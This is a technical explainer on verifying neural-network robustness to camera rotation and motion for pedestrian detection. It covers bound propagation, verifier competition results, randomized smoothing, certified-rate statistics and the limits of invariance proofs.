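The method finds the lower line by calculating the pixel's brightness at a few sample angles and choosing the line that never rises above these values and has the smallest average gap below them. Suppose the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.20 at 0°, 0.35 at 1° and 0.40 at 2°. The best lower line is 0.20 + 0.10·θ, where θ is the angle in degrees. It matches the brightness at 0° and 2° and is 0.05 below it at 1°.

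The true curve may still dip below this line between the samples. To rule that out, the method needs a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per degree, and Super-DeepG divides a 2° interval into 10 parts of 0.2° and calculates the gap at the midpoint of each. No angle is more than 0.1° from a midpoint, so the gap can be at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 smaller than at the nearest midpoint. This 0.05 is the margin. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is 0.01, the curve could lie up to 0.04 below the line, so lowering the line by 0.04 makes it valid for every angle in the interval. With 100 parts, the margin would be 0.005.

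The upper line works the same way. DeepG finds its lines pixel by pixel with a general optimisation program, then repeatedly subdivides the part of the interval where the bound is worst. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG can calculate the best slope through each sample with a formula and keep the best line. It also divides the interval into equal parts, which lets a graphics processor handle all pixels at once.

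### Carrying the bounds through the network

The verifier now has two lines for every pixel, and it calculates similar lines for every value inside the network, layer by layer. Keeping the angle in the formulas gives tighter bounds. Suppose one pixel brightens as 0.4 + 0.1·θ while its neighbour darkens as 0.6 − 0.1·θ, with θ between 0° and 2°. Their sum is always 1. If the verifier kept only the range of each pixel, 0.4 to 0.6 for both, it could only bound the sum between 0.8 and 1.2.

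Additions and multiplications by fixed weights keep the lines straight, but the steps between them can bend the lines. This step is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If a value z can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the ReLU's output follows a bent line, which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines again. The tightest straight line above it is 0.75·(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. In a deep network, these errors can accumulate until the bounds are useless.

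At the last layer, the verifier compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the pedestrian score is at least 2.1 and the score for "no pedestrian" is at most 1.8, the network is right at every angle in the interval. If the bounds are 1.7 and 1.9, the proof fails, although the network may still be right at every angle.

### What Super-DeepG has proved

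The certified rate is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds over the whole range. If the range includes 0°, the certified rate cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, because the network must also classify the unrotated image correctly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 test images for each row of this table. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes.

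| Images | Range | Width of each interval | Accuracy without rotation | Certified rate | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 0.13 s |
| MNIST | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.9 s |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 0.02° | 59% | 18% | too large to run | 3.7 s |

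On MNIST, the proof succeeded for every digit that the network recognised when upright. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded for 65 of the 74 recognised images, and on TinyImageNet for 18 of 59. Super-DeepG was faster than DeepG partly because it ran on a graphics card, while DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

Splitting the range into smaller intervals raised the certified rate more than changing any other setting. On MNIST, the rate rose from 86% with 6° intervals to 98% with 1° intervals, because a straight line fits a short piece of a curve much better than a long one. Dividing each interval into more parts when calculating the margin helped little, because a smaller margin does not make the curve straighter. Ten sample angles were enough. But every interval needs its own proof, so the TinyImageNet range took 500 proofs per image, and an image counts as certified only if all 500 succeed.

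In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), Batten, Zheng and colleagues enclosed each curve with several connected lines instead of single straight ones. With 6° intervals on MNIST, this certified 91% of the images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG, but took 28 seconds per image instead of about one. FGV, an older tool, keeps only a range for each pixel. On the CIFAR-10 network, it never certified more than 23% of the images, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree and over seven minutes per image.

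These networks have at most a few million parameters, and none detects pedestrians. The results show that the method works on small images and that the proofs become harder as images and networks grow.

### Violated, not proved and timed out

A low certified rate can have several causes, and a report on a verification run should count them separately.

| Outcome | What it means | What to do next |
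|---|---|---|
| Proved | The network is right at every angle in the interval | Record the interval, the interpolation and the fill for empty corners |
| Violated | The network is wrong at a known angle | Treat it as a failed test and inspect the image |
| Not proved | The bounds are too loose, and no failing angle is known | Split the interval or use tighter bounds |
| Timed out | The program reached its time limit | Allow more time, or report the image as undecided |

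Some verifiers search the whole space between the bounds and return an image that the network gets wrong. To confirm a violation, the team has to find an actual angle at which the network fails, because the bounds also admit images that no rotation produces. For example, the left half of an image might have the brightness it would have at 1° and the right half the brightness it would have at 2°.

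Sampled tests and proofs therefore complement each other. Of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network recognises 74 upright and is proved correct at every angle on 65, so the share it gets right at every angle lies between 65% and 74%. The upper figure falls when a test finds a failing angle for another image, and the lower figure rises with each new proof. The team can focus its computing time on the images that have neither a proof nor a known failing angle.

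### Camera motion in three dimensions

A real camera also pitches up and down, yaws from side to side and changes position. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Batten and colleagues to all six camera motions. The paper is from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence.

They use the fact that two pictures of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a mapping that sends straight lines to straight lines. If the camera turns by the rotation R and moves by t, the mapping is

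H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹

where K contains the focal length and image centre, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the camera's distance from it. With H known, the software can again calculate each pixel's brightness as a function of the motion and enclose the curve between lines.

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so the mapping holds for scenes of any shape, including people. For a roll, the mapping is exactly the image rotation that DeepG handles. But if the camera changes position, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover things behind them, so the formula works only for flat objects such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. A team checking a pedestrian detector could therefore use this method for pitch and yaw but not for changes of position.

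Durand and colleagues applied the method to networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, using 100 images from each dataset. Each rotation ranged from 0° to 5° and each shift from 0 to 1 metre. The table gives the share of images with a complete proof.

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
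| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward shift | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways shift | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical shift | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The traffic-sign runs included 178 timeouts, compared with two for CIFAR-10 and none for MNIST, and verification took about an hour and a half on average. The 0% therefore does not mean that the networks misread every sign when the camera moved. The timed-out cases are undecided, and in the others the solver may have found only an image between the bounds. Durand and colleagues still interpret the result as evidence of real weakness, because the competition had already shown that these networks fail under small changes in pixel brightness.

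The effect of 5° of pitch or yaw also depends on the focal length, which limits what can be concluded from the figures. MNIST digits have no camera to take a focal length from, so Durand and colleagues chose one that gave reasonable-looking changes. This choice does not affect roll.

In a more realistic case, they examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The classifier had not been trained for robustness. The proof succeeded for 16% of the test images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres and for only 1% when it could turn by 1°. These are again certified rates, so the classifier does not necessarily fail on the other 99% of images when the camera turns by 1°, but a developer could not use this proof as evidence for those images.

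The certified rate fell quickly as the range grew. For yaw on MNIST, it was 76% at 1°, 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Some of this decline comes from actual errors at larger angles and some from looser bounds. The Super-DeepG results suggest that splitting the range would recover part of the loss, although the two studies used different networks and verifiers.

Durand and colleagues also varied the padding used to fill the empty areas. For a yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of images with black padding and 33% with grey. Repeating the edge pixels or mirroring the image raised the rate to 42%, while wrapping the image around from the opposite side gave 35%. At 5°, the rates were all between 7% and 9%. On the traffic signs, mirrored padding changed nothing, so black borders do not explain the 0% rate.

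None of these methods covers a person who leans or falls while the street stays level. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) offers a possible way to cover this case. The method splits a scene into objects, gives each its own rotation or shift, calculates bounds for each object and combines them into bounds for the whole image. The paper's scenes were simple simulations, such as a pole balancing on a cart. Using the method for a pedestrian would also require knowing what the background behind the person looks like.

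### How large a network verifiers can handle

The VNN-COMP competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of tasks. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It uses linear bounds like those above and splits the problem into smaller cases whenever the bounds are too loose.

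According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. The tasks range from aircraft collision avoidance to sentence classification, so the total is no guide to how a verifier would do on street scenes. Results on individual image tasks are more useful:

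- On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. They concern changes in brightness, some of them to a single pixel.
- On a TinyImageNet classifier with 3.6 million parameters, it settled 177 of 200 tasks, with 139 proofs and 38 violations.
- On 60 tasks chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, it settled 38. The networks had undergone training meant to make proofs easier.
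- On the traffic signs, it found violations in 36 of 45 tasks and proved none. These networks are unusual because they round most of their internal numbers to +1 or −1 to save energy.

Whether a proof succeeds depends at least as much on the size of the change as on the number of parameters. Several tools settled 99 of the 100 tasks in MetaRoom, a set of tasks about camera motion in indoor scenes, but the camera turns by only about 0.00025° in either direction. At about 0.0005° per proof, covering −10° to +10° would take about 40,000 proofs for each image.

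Larger images also make verification harder. The competition includes a detector based on YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, but it takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels and its main part is much smaller than the original. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has almost 800 times as many input values. The competition's vision transformers use the design behind many current vision models, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

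Verifiers contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the help of an AI coding tool. A team can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer by running two independently written verifiers and investigating any disagreement.

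Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a network can behave differently from its proof when a score gap is extremely small. In 2025, VNN-COMP's organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Requiring a gap of at least, say, 0.001, rather than any positive gap, gives some protection, provided the team has measured how much the scores differ between the verifier's computer and the car's.

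The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several runs of the same network. Users can therefore state an invariance directly, as a comparison of two outputs, without specifying the correct output.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger networks, because it treats the network as a black box. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input changes the distribution of the noisy inputs only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

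Suppose the noise consists of random rotations with a standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p for each run. If the rotations added up exactly, the vote would stay the same for every rotation smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 5° and 100 runs that all give the same answer, p is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, and r is about 9.4°. With 1,000 such runs, r rises to about 13.7°.

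In practice, rotating a picture by 3° and then by 4° does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by 7°, because each rotation blurs the picture. A valid guarantee must allow for this difference.

For boxes, the system can use the median instead of a vote, as *COMMIT* (2024) does for systems that combine several sensors. Its algorithm splits the range of a transformation into small intervals and samples many boxes for each. It ranks the samples to derive limits for the box coordinates, then uses these limits to calculate the smallest possible overlap with the true box. It divides the permitted error probability among the intervals so the overall result holds with the stated confidence.

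The guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which is why Cohen and colleagues ruled out smoothing for aircraft. It also applies only to the smoothed system, not to the plain network. A car that processed ten images a second and used 1,000 noisy copies of each would have to run the network 10,000 times a second.

### Proofs about boxes

A proof about a detector has to cover the position of the box as well as the class. *VerifIoU* (2024) does this for a network that draws a single box around a runway. The verifier first calculates a range for each edge of the box and then the lowest IoU that these ranges allow.

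The method of calculating this minimum affects what can be proved. Suppose the true box is 40 by 100 pixels and each predicted edge is at most 3 pixels off. A simple method bounds each operation separately. The shared area is at least 34 × 94 = 3,196 pixels, and the predicted box is at most 46 × 106 = 4,876 pixels. The combined area is then at most 4,000 + 4,876 − 3,196 = 5,680 pixels, so the IoU is at least 0.56. But the largest predicted box cannot also have the smallest shared area. The true minimum is 3,196 / 4,000, or about 0.80, which occurs when all four edges are 3 pixels inside the true box. With a required IoU of 0.7, the simple method would fail to prove a property that holds. *VerifIoU* includes both kinds of calculation and found the exact one better overall on its runway task.

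The method assumes that the true box stays still, which is right for changes in noise or brightness, but a rotation moves the box. Splitting the range of angles into small intervals would limit this movement within each interval. Over 0.1°, a person 500 pixels from the centre moves by less than one pixel, so the verifier could add one pixel to the tolerance.

Most pedestrian detectors propose many boxes and then discard those that overlap a higher-scoring box, a step called non-maximum suppression. *VerifIoU* leaves this step to future work. The YOLO task in VNN-COMP avoids it by requiring only that at least one box in the raw output still reports the object with a high enough score. Such a proof would show that the network does not miss the object entirely, but a later step could still remove the box. Cohen and colleagues also leave object detection to future work, so their certified rates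 for rotation apply only to classifiers.

### Networks that are invariant by design

Developers can also build rotation invariance into the network, which could make a separate proof for each image unnecessary. Ordinary convolutional networks do something similar for shifts by applying the same filters at every position.

A group-equivariant network extends this to rotations. The simplest version applies each filter at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Rotating the image by 90° then rotates the four resulting maps and makes them swap places. If the last layer averages over all positions and orientations, the final score stays exactly the same. This follows from the network's structure alone, so it holds for every image and any learned weights.

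The guarantee is exact for quarter turns because they move every pixel of a square grid onto another pixel. A turn of 10° moves the pixel at (1, 0) to (0.985, 0.174), where there is no pixel, so the software has to estimate the value from neighbouring pixels. Only multiples of 90° work for the whole grid, although some other angles work for a few pixels. For example, a turn of about 36.9° moves (5, 0) exactly to (4, 3), but it moves (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A network with 36 orientations in steps of 10° would therefore be exactly equivariant for continuous images but only approximately equivariant for images made of pixels.

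The shrinking steps that Azulay and Weiss linked to errors under shifts can also break the guarantee for quarter turns. Suppose a layer keeps every second value in a row of eight, at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. After a half turn, these positions hold the values that were at 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the layer keeps the four values it dropped before. With nine values, it keeps those at positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a half turn only reverses their order.

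A car's camera rolls by a few degrees and never by 90°, so the exact guarantee for 90° rotations doesn't cover the angles that matter. The team still has to test or prove invariance from −10° to +10°. Full invariance can also be harmful, because some signs, such as arrows, change meaning when rotated by 90°.

Rotating the input to a standard pose suits small angles better. The system measures the camera's roll and turns the image back by that amount before passing it to the network. If the measurement were perfect and rotation lost no detail, the network would receive the same picture at every roll angle. With a measurement error of up to 0.5°, the remaining roll lies between −0.5° and +0.5°. This is a twentieth of the original range, so a proof is much more likely to succeed. The levelled picture still has some blur and empty corners that depend on the original roll, so the team should include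 the levelling step in its tests and proofs.

The guarantee then depends on the roll sensor. An accelerometer alone is not enough because it cannot distinguish gravity from the sideways force in a bend. At a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g, it would indicate a tilt of about 17° on a level road. A second network could estimate the roll from the image, but the team would have to verify that network as well.

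Training on rotated images doesn't guarantee rotation invariance, even for the training images. It can make violations rarer, as it did in experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, and the team then measures the improvement with tests.

Developers can also include the verifier's bounds in training, so that the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. This can greatly help a weak verifier. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, FGV certified 63% of images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with at most 23% on a network of the same design trained without the bounds. Super-DeepG certified about 63% and 65% on the same two networks, so FGV's gain came mainly from making the network easier for that tool to verify.

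## What a passed check says about the error rate

A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" for every image passes every invariance check and satisfies the height limit, but it misses every pedestrian. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dogs" for every input and is perfectly robust but unreliable. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gives a single class a probability of 0.75 whatever the input, and whose answer a certification method would certify everywhere.

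A classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" passes a plain invariance check because its answer never changes, so a team using that check also needs to measure accuracy. A check that also requires the right answer exposes the classifier, provided the test images include pedestrians. But if 95 of 100 test images show empty streets, the classifier still has a certified rate of 95%, so the team should report the rate for images with pedestrians separately.

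### Combining accuracy with the violation rate

Suppose a transformation g, such as a rotation within the chosen range, keeps the true label of every image. If the classifier is wrong on g(I), then either it was already wrong on the original image I, or its answer changed between I and g(I). It follows that

error rate on transformed images ≤ error rate on originals + violation rate

Suppose a network misses the pedestrian in 2% of the images that contain one, and its answer changes under rotation on 1.5% of the same images. Its miss rate after rotation is then at most 2% + 1.5% = 3.5%. The rate is 3.5% if the network loses a pedestrian every time its answer changes, and 0.5% if it finds one every time. For the constant classifier, the limit is 100% + 0%, so the perfect invariance result doesn't lower it.

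If a team rotates only the 98% of images on which the network found the pedestrian, it measures the violation rate among those images. The limit is then 2% + 0.98 × 1.5% = 3.47%. Equivalently, the network is right both before and after rotation on 0.98 × 0.985 = 96.53% of all images. Zhao and colleagues summarise their approach with a similar product, in which reliability equals generalisability times robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) makes a related split of the error under worst-case changes into the ordinary error and a "boundary error", which comes from correctly classified inputs that a small change can push into another class.

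The limit applies only to the angles used to measure the violation rate. If they were chosen at random, it limits the error rate at random angles. To limit the share of images that fail at one or more angles, the violation rate must be based on the worst angle for each image. Both terms must come from the same kind of images. If the rotation changes the true label of some images, for instance by moving a person out of the frame, the share of those images must be added to the sum.

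A tester with labelled images can count the misses after rotation, which gives a more precise answer than the sum. The inequality is more useful when the violation rate comes from a large set of unlabelled recordings. The tester then doesn't know which frames contain pedestrians and has to assume that all the violations fall on those frames. If 10% of the frames contain a pedestrian and the network changes its answer on 0.15% of all frames, the violation rate on frames with pedestrians could be as high as 0.15% / 0.10 = 1.5%.

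### Confidence intervals for certified rates

A proof removes the uncertainty about angles within one image, but the images are still a sample. If a verifier certifies 98 of 100 images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the certified rate, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from about 93% to 99.8%. If the true rate were 93%, the chance of certifying 98 or more of 100 images would be only about 2.5%, and the chance of certifying 98 or fewer would be similarly small if the true rate were 99.8%. With 980 of 1,000 images certified, the interval narrows to between 96.9% and 98.8%.

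Simpler formulas can mislead near 100%. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculate the upper limit for a failure rate m, measured on N images, as

m + z · √(m(1 − m)/N)

where z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. For two failures in 100 images, this gives 4.7%, while the exact method gives 7.0%. With no failures, the formula gives a limit of 0%, however few images the team tested. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, mention Hoeffding's inequality instead. It is always valid but very cautious, and for 98 of 100 images it gives a lower limit of about 84%.

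Mangal and colleagues also proved that if the true label stays the same throughout the permitted range of changes, accuracy on changed images is at least the certified rate on the originals. This holds even if an adversary picks the worst change for every image. Their theorem concerns small changes to pixel values, but the same reasoning works for rotation. If the certified rate is at least 93%, the network is wrong on at most 7% of rotated images, whichever angles in the range occur.

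The interval applies only to images from the same roads, seasons and cameras as the sample, and only to one trained network. Training usually starts from random weights, so a different random seed produces a different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how much certified robustness varies between such networks. For networks trained on MNIST digits, the standard deviation was larger than the biggest improvement reported in any of 11 papers on raising certified robustness. A team that retrains its network therefore has to run the proofs again, even with the same data and training procedure.

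### Weighting images by how often they occur in use

A certified rate or a violation rate counts every test image equally, although some situations occur far more often than others on the road. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of daytime images, 1% of images at dusk and 20% of images from steeply banked roads. If these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the images the camera records in use, the overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.38%. A test with equal numbers of each would give about 7%. This is why reliability engineers use an operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use.

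Zhao and colleagues combined an operational profile with robustness tests. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability of a misclassification as

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. They estimate Opᵢ from the density of the collected data and λᵢ by running the network on random inputs from the cell. The cells are smaller than the smallest distance between examples of different classes in the data, so that each should have only one correct label.

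The table compares their estimates with the ordinary test error. In the first dataset, the network has to classify points in a square.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated error is almost three times the test error, so the network often fails on slightly changed versions of images it classifies correctly. On MNIST, the weighting lowers the estimate by about two thirds, because inputs rarely fall in the cells with the most errors.

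Zhao and colleagues list six assumptions that the estimates depend on. One is that the dataset represents actual use, although developers often collect balanced data, which over-represents rare classes. Another is that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. For rotation, a team could use the roll angles its vehicles have recorded instead of assuming an even spread. The method also assumes that a minimum distance between classes exists and can be estimated from the data, that each cell therefore has a single correct label, and that the estimates for different cells are independent.

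The remaining assumption, that the network is better than random guessing in every cell, is the most troublesome for missed pedestrians. The method needs it because many cells contain no labelled example, and in those cells it takes the network's majority answer as the correct label. If the network misses nearly everyone in a certain kind of clothing, its majority answer in those cells is "no pedestrian", and the method counts the misses as correct.

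The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For the photographs, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers and examined only the 23,000 most likely cells. At 6.7 seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours. Dong, Huang and colleagues (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, 2021) instead chose regions at random and calculated the uncertainty this adds. They applied the method to object detectors on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. They assessed only how the detectors classified objects, and left box positions and object tracking for later work.

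Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that a search for violations that ignores the operational profile may mostly test inputs that hardly ever occur. However, a rare input can still lead to a death, so a team should not rely on the profile alone to decide which violations to fix.

Even a correctly weighted error rate can hide the most serious errors if it counts misses and false alarms together. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this with conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with what the assessor already knows. They found that records without the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.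 In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, an error rate of 0.008%. But if only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 2% of them. A count of invariance violations has the same weakness unless the tester records which of the two answers was wrong.

### From single frames to whole encounters

An encounter between a car and a pedestrian spans many frames. Missing the pedestrian in one frame is often harmless because the tracking software fills the gap, but a long run of misses is much more dangerous. *The missing link*, by Salay and colleagues, therefore defines dangerous sequences of errors for each driving situation and calculates their probability from single-frame error rates. The calculation depends on whether the errors are independent. The paper treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent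 from frame to frame, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car continue for as long as that car is in view.

Suppose five misses in a row prevent the car from braking in time, and the network misses a pedestrian in 3.5% of frames. The probability of missing any given five frames in a row depends on how the misses are correlated, even when the single-frame error rate stays the same. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.035⁵, or about one in 19 million. If each miss has a 90% chance of leading to another in the next frame, the probability is 0.035 × 0.9⁴, or about 2.3%. If the network misses the same 3.5% of people in every frame, the probability is 3.5%.

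Misses caused by camera roll probably come in runs of consecutive frames, because a car leans at a similar angle for several seconds in a long bend. To measure these runs, a tester can apply a smoothly changing roll to whole recorded sequences and report the longest run of misses for each pedestrian. Rotating each frame by a new random angle would break up the runs and make the network look safer than it is.

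Simulations support the emphasis on runs. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car that used an imperfect detector to follow another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

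*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimated that severe perception misses must occur less than once in 10,000 cases for an automated vehicle to have severe accidents on motorways no more often than human drivers. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, supporting such a claim with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent trials without a severe miss.

### Passes and failures as evidence

A pass and a failure usually do not carry the same weight. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose safe networks pass a rotation check 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass it 60% of the time, and a team considers it equally likely that its network is safe or unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the network is safe after a pass is

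0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

and after a failure it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%

Passing the check changes the team's estimate by 11 percentage points, and failing it changes the estimate by 39. Many unsafe networks pass because their faults are unrelated to rotation. For example, they may miss children or people in dark clothes at any angle.

The asymmetry depends on safe networks rarely failing the check. In the study by Hu and colleagues, none of the 13 networks met the requirements, which were based on human performance. If a check is so strict that safe and unsafe networks all fail it, a failure doesn't help a team tell which kind it has.

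Passing several checks adds evidence only if the checks detect different faults. Two independent checks with the pass rates above would raise the probability from 50% to about 71%. But a network that passes at every even angle will probably pass at most odd angles too, so the second result adds little.

Training the network on the checked property also makes a later pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that after such training, 99% of safe networks and 95% of unsafe ones pass. A pass now raises the probability that the network is safe from 50% to only 51%, while a failure still lowers it to 17%. The training may well have made the network safer, and the team can allow for that in its starting estimate. But it needs other evidence of the improvement, such as labelled images or a property not used in training.

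A network trained with TRADES, a widely used method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, can do better on the check without finding more people. TRADES rewards correct answers and also similar outputs on an original image and its altered version. According to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), the second reward applies whether or not the network classifies the original correctly, so the network can get it by missing the same person in both images. For example, training might lower the violation rate from 1.5% to 0.2% while raising the miss rate on upright images from 2% to 2.6%. The upper limit on the miss rate after rotation would fall from 3.5% to 2.8%, but the network would miss more people overall because upright images are far more common on the road.

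Dong and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in their robots. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated misclassification rate for the underwater vehicle, but it also reduced the mean average precision of the ground robot's detector from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make the detector less reliable overall.

### When invariance is a fault

A network can also be invariant to changes that should alter its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to ignore small pixel changes were more vulnerable to this error than ordinary networks.

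Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a network proven to keep the correct label on 87% of the MNIST test images if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given digit image, they looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then copied parts of the difference into the first image, staying within the permitted range, and asked people what they saw. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and only 12% of those altered by hand.

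The proof was valid, but it covered such a wide range of changes that a changed image could show a different digit, and the network was certain to keep the old answer. The same can happen with pedestrians. Suppose a verifier proves that a network answers "no pedestrian" for a photograph of an empty street, no matter how up to 200 of its pixels are changed. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels high and 8 pixels wide covers at most 160 pixels. The proof would guarantee that the network misses such a pedestrian added anywhere in that photograph.

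Defenders of robustness research reply that sensible ranges avoid this. Zhao and colleagues cite measurements on real image datasets showing that half the smallest distance between images of different classes was three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness studies usually allow. Mangal and colleagues' theorem assumes that classes are separated. However, those measurements cover only images in the datasets. Tramèr and colleagues created images that lie between the existing ones, and people labelled them differently from the originals. They also proved that defining a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A team therefore cannot rely on a general measure of image similarity and has to justify the range for each property.

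Camera roll is one of the easier cases, because no rotation of up to 10 degrees turns a pedestrian into something else. When the team tests changes such as noise, blur or covered patches, it should also test changes that ought to alter the network's answer. For example, it can insert a pedestrian into a picture of an empty street and check that the network reports one, which a network that always answers "no pedestrian" will not do.

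### Whether certification is worth its cost

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is worthwhile mainly because tests with known attacks don't show how a network will handle new ones. For years, researchers published defences against altered images, and other researchers soon defeated those defences. A valid proof covers every change in the range. Mangal and colleagues also dispute the common belief that robustness must reduce accuracy. If the classes are far enough apart, a function exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify, although they acknowledge that it may still be hard to learn.

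They accept that proofs for finished networks are slow, citing methods that needed up to five minutes per image on a small network and still left about a fifth of the cases undecided. They therefore prefer networks built for certification, in which developers limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If this limit is K and the best score leads the next by Δ, no change smaller than Δ/K can reverse the decision. With a lead of 0.6 and a limit of 2, for example, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse it. The check takes a single run of the network, so a car could perform it while driving. However, the attention layers in many current vision models have no such limit unless developers redesign them.

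Cullen and colleagues take the opposite view, at least for security. They stress that a certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same answer, which may be wrong. An image that an attacker has altered can also receive a certificate, and an attacker who sees the certificates can use them to find better attacks. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections.

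Much of this disagreement comes from using certificates at different times. Before deployment, the tester has labels and can count only the images on which the network is both certified and correct, which gives the rate Mangal and colleagues use in their theorem. In a moving car, nobody has labels, and a certificate shows only that the network's answer would stay the same under any permitted change to the image. The network can therefore miss a pedestrian and still be certified. Camera roll is not an attack, so the risk of attackers exploiting certificates matters less there, but the risk of false confidence remains.

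Certifiers can also contain bugs, as several verifiers in VNN-COMP did. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found a fault in a published certifier that uses limits on how fast the network's scores can change. In a small example, the program certified that no change to the input, however large, would alter the answer, even though two classes had equal scores and the input therefore lay exactly on the boundary between them. The paper's own certifier has a computer-checked proof of correctness.

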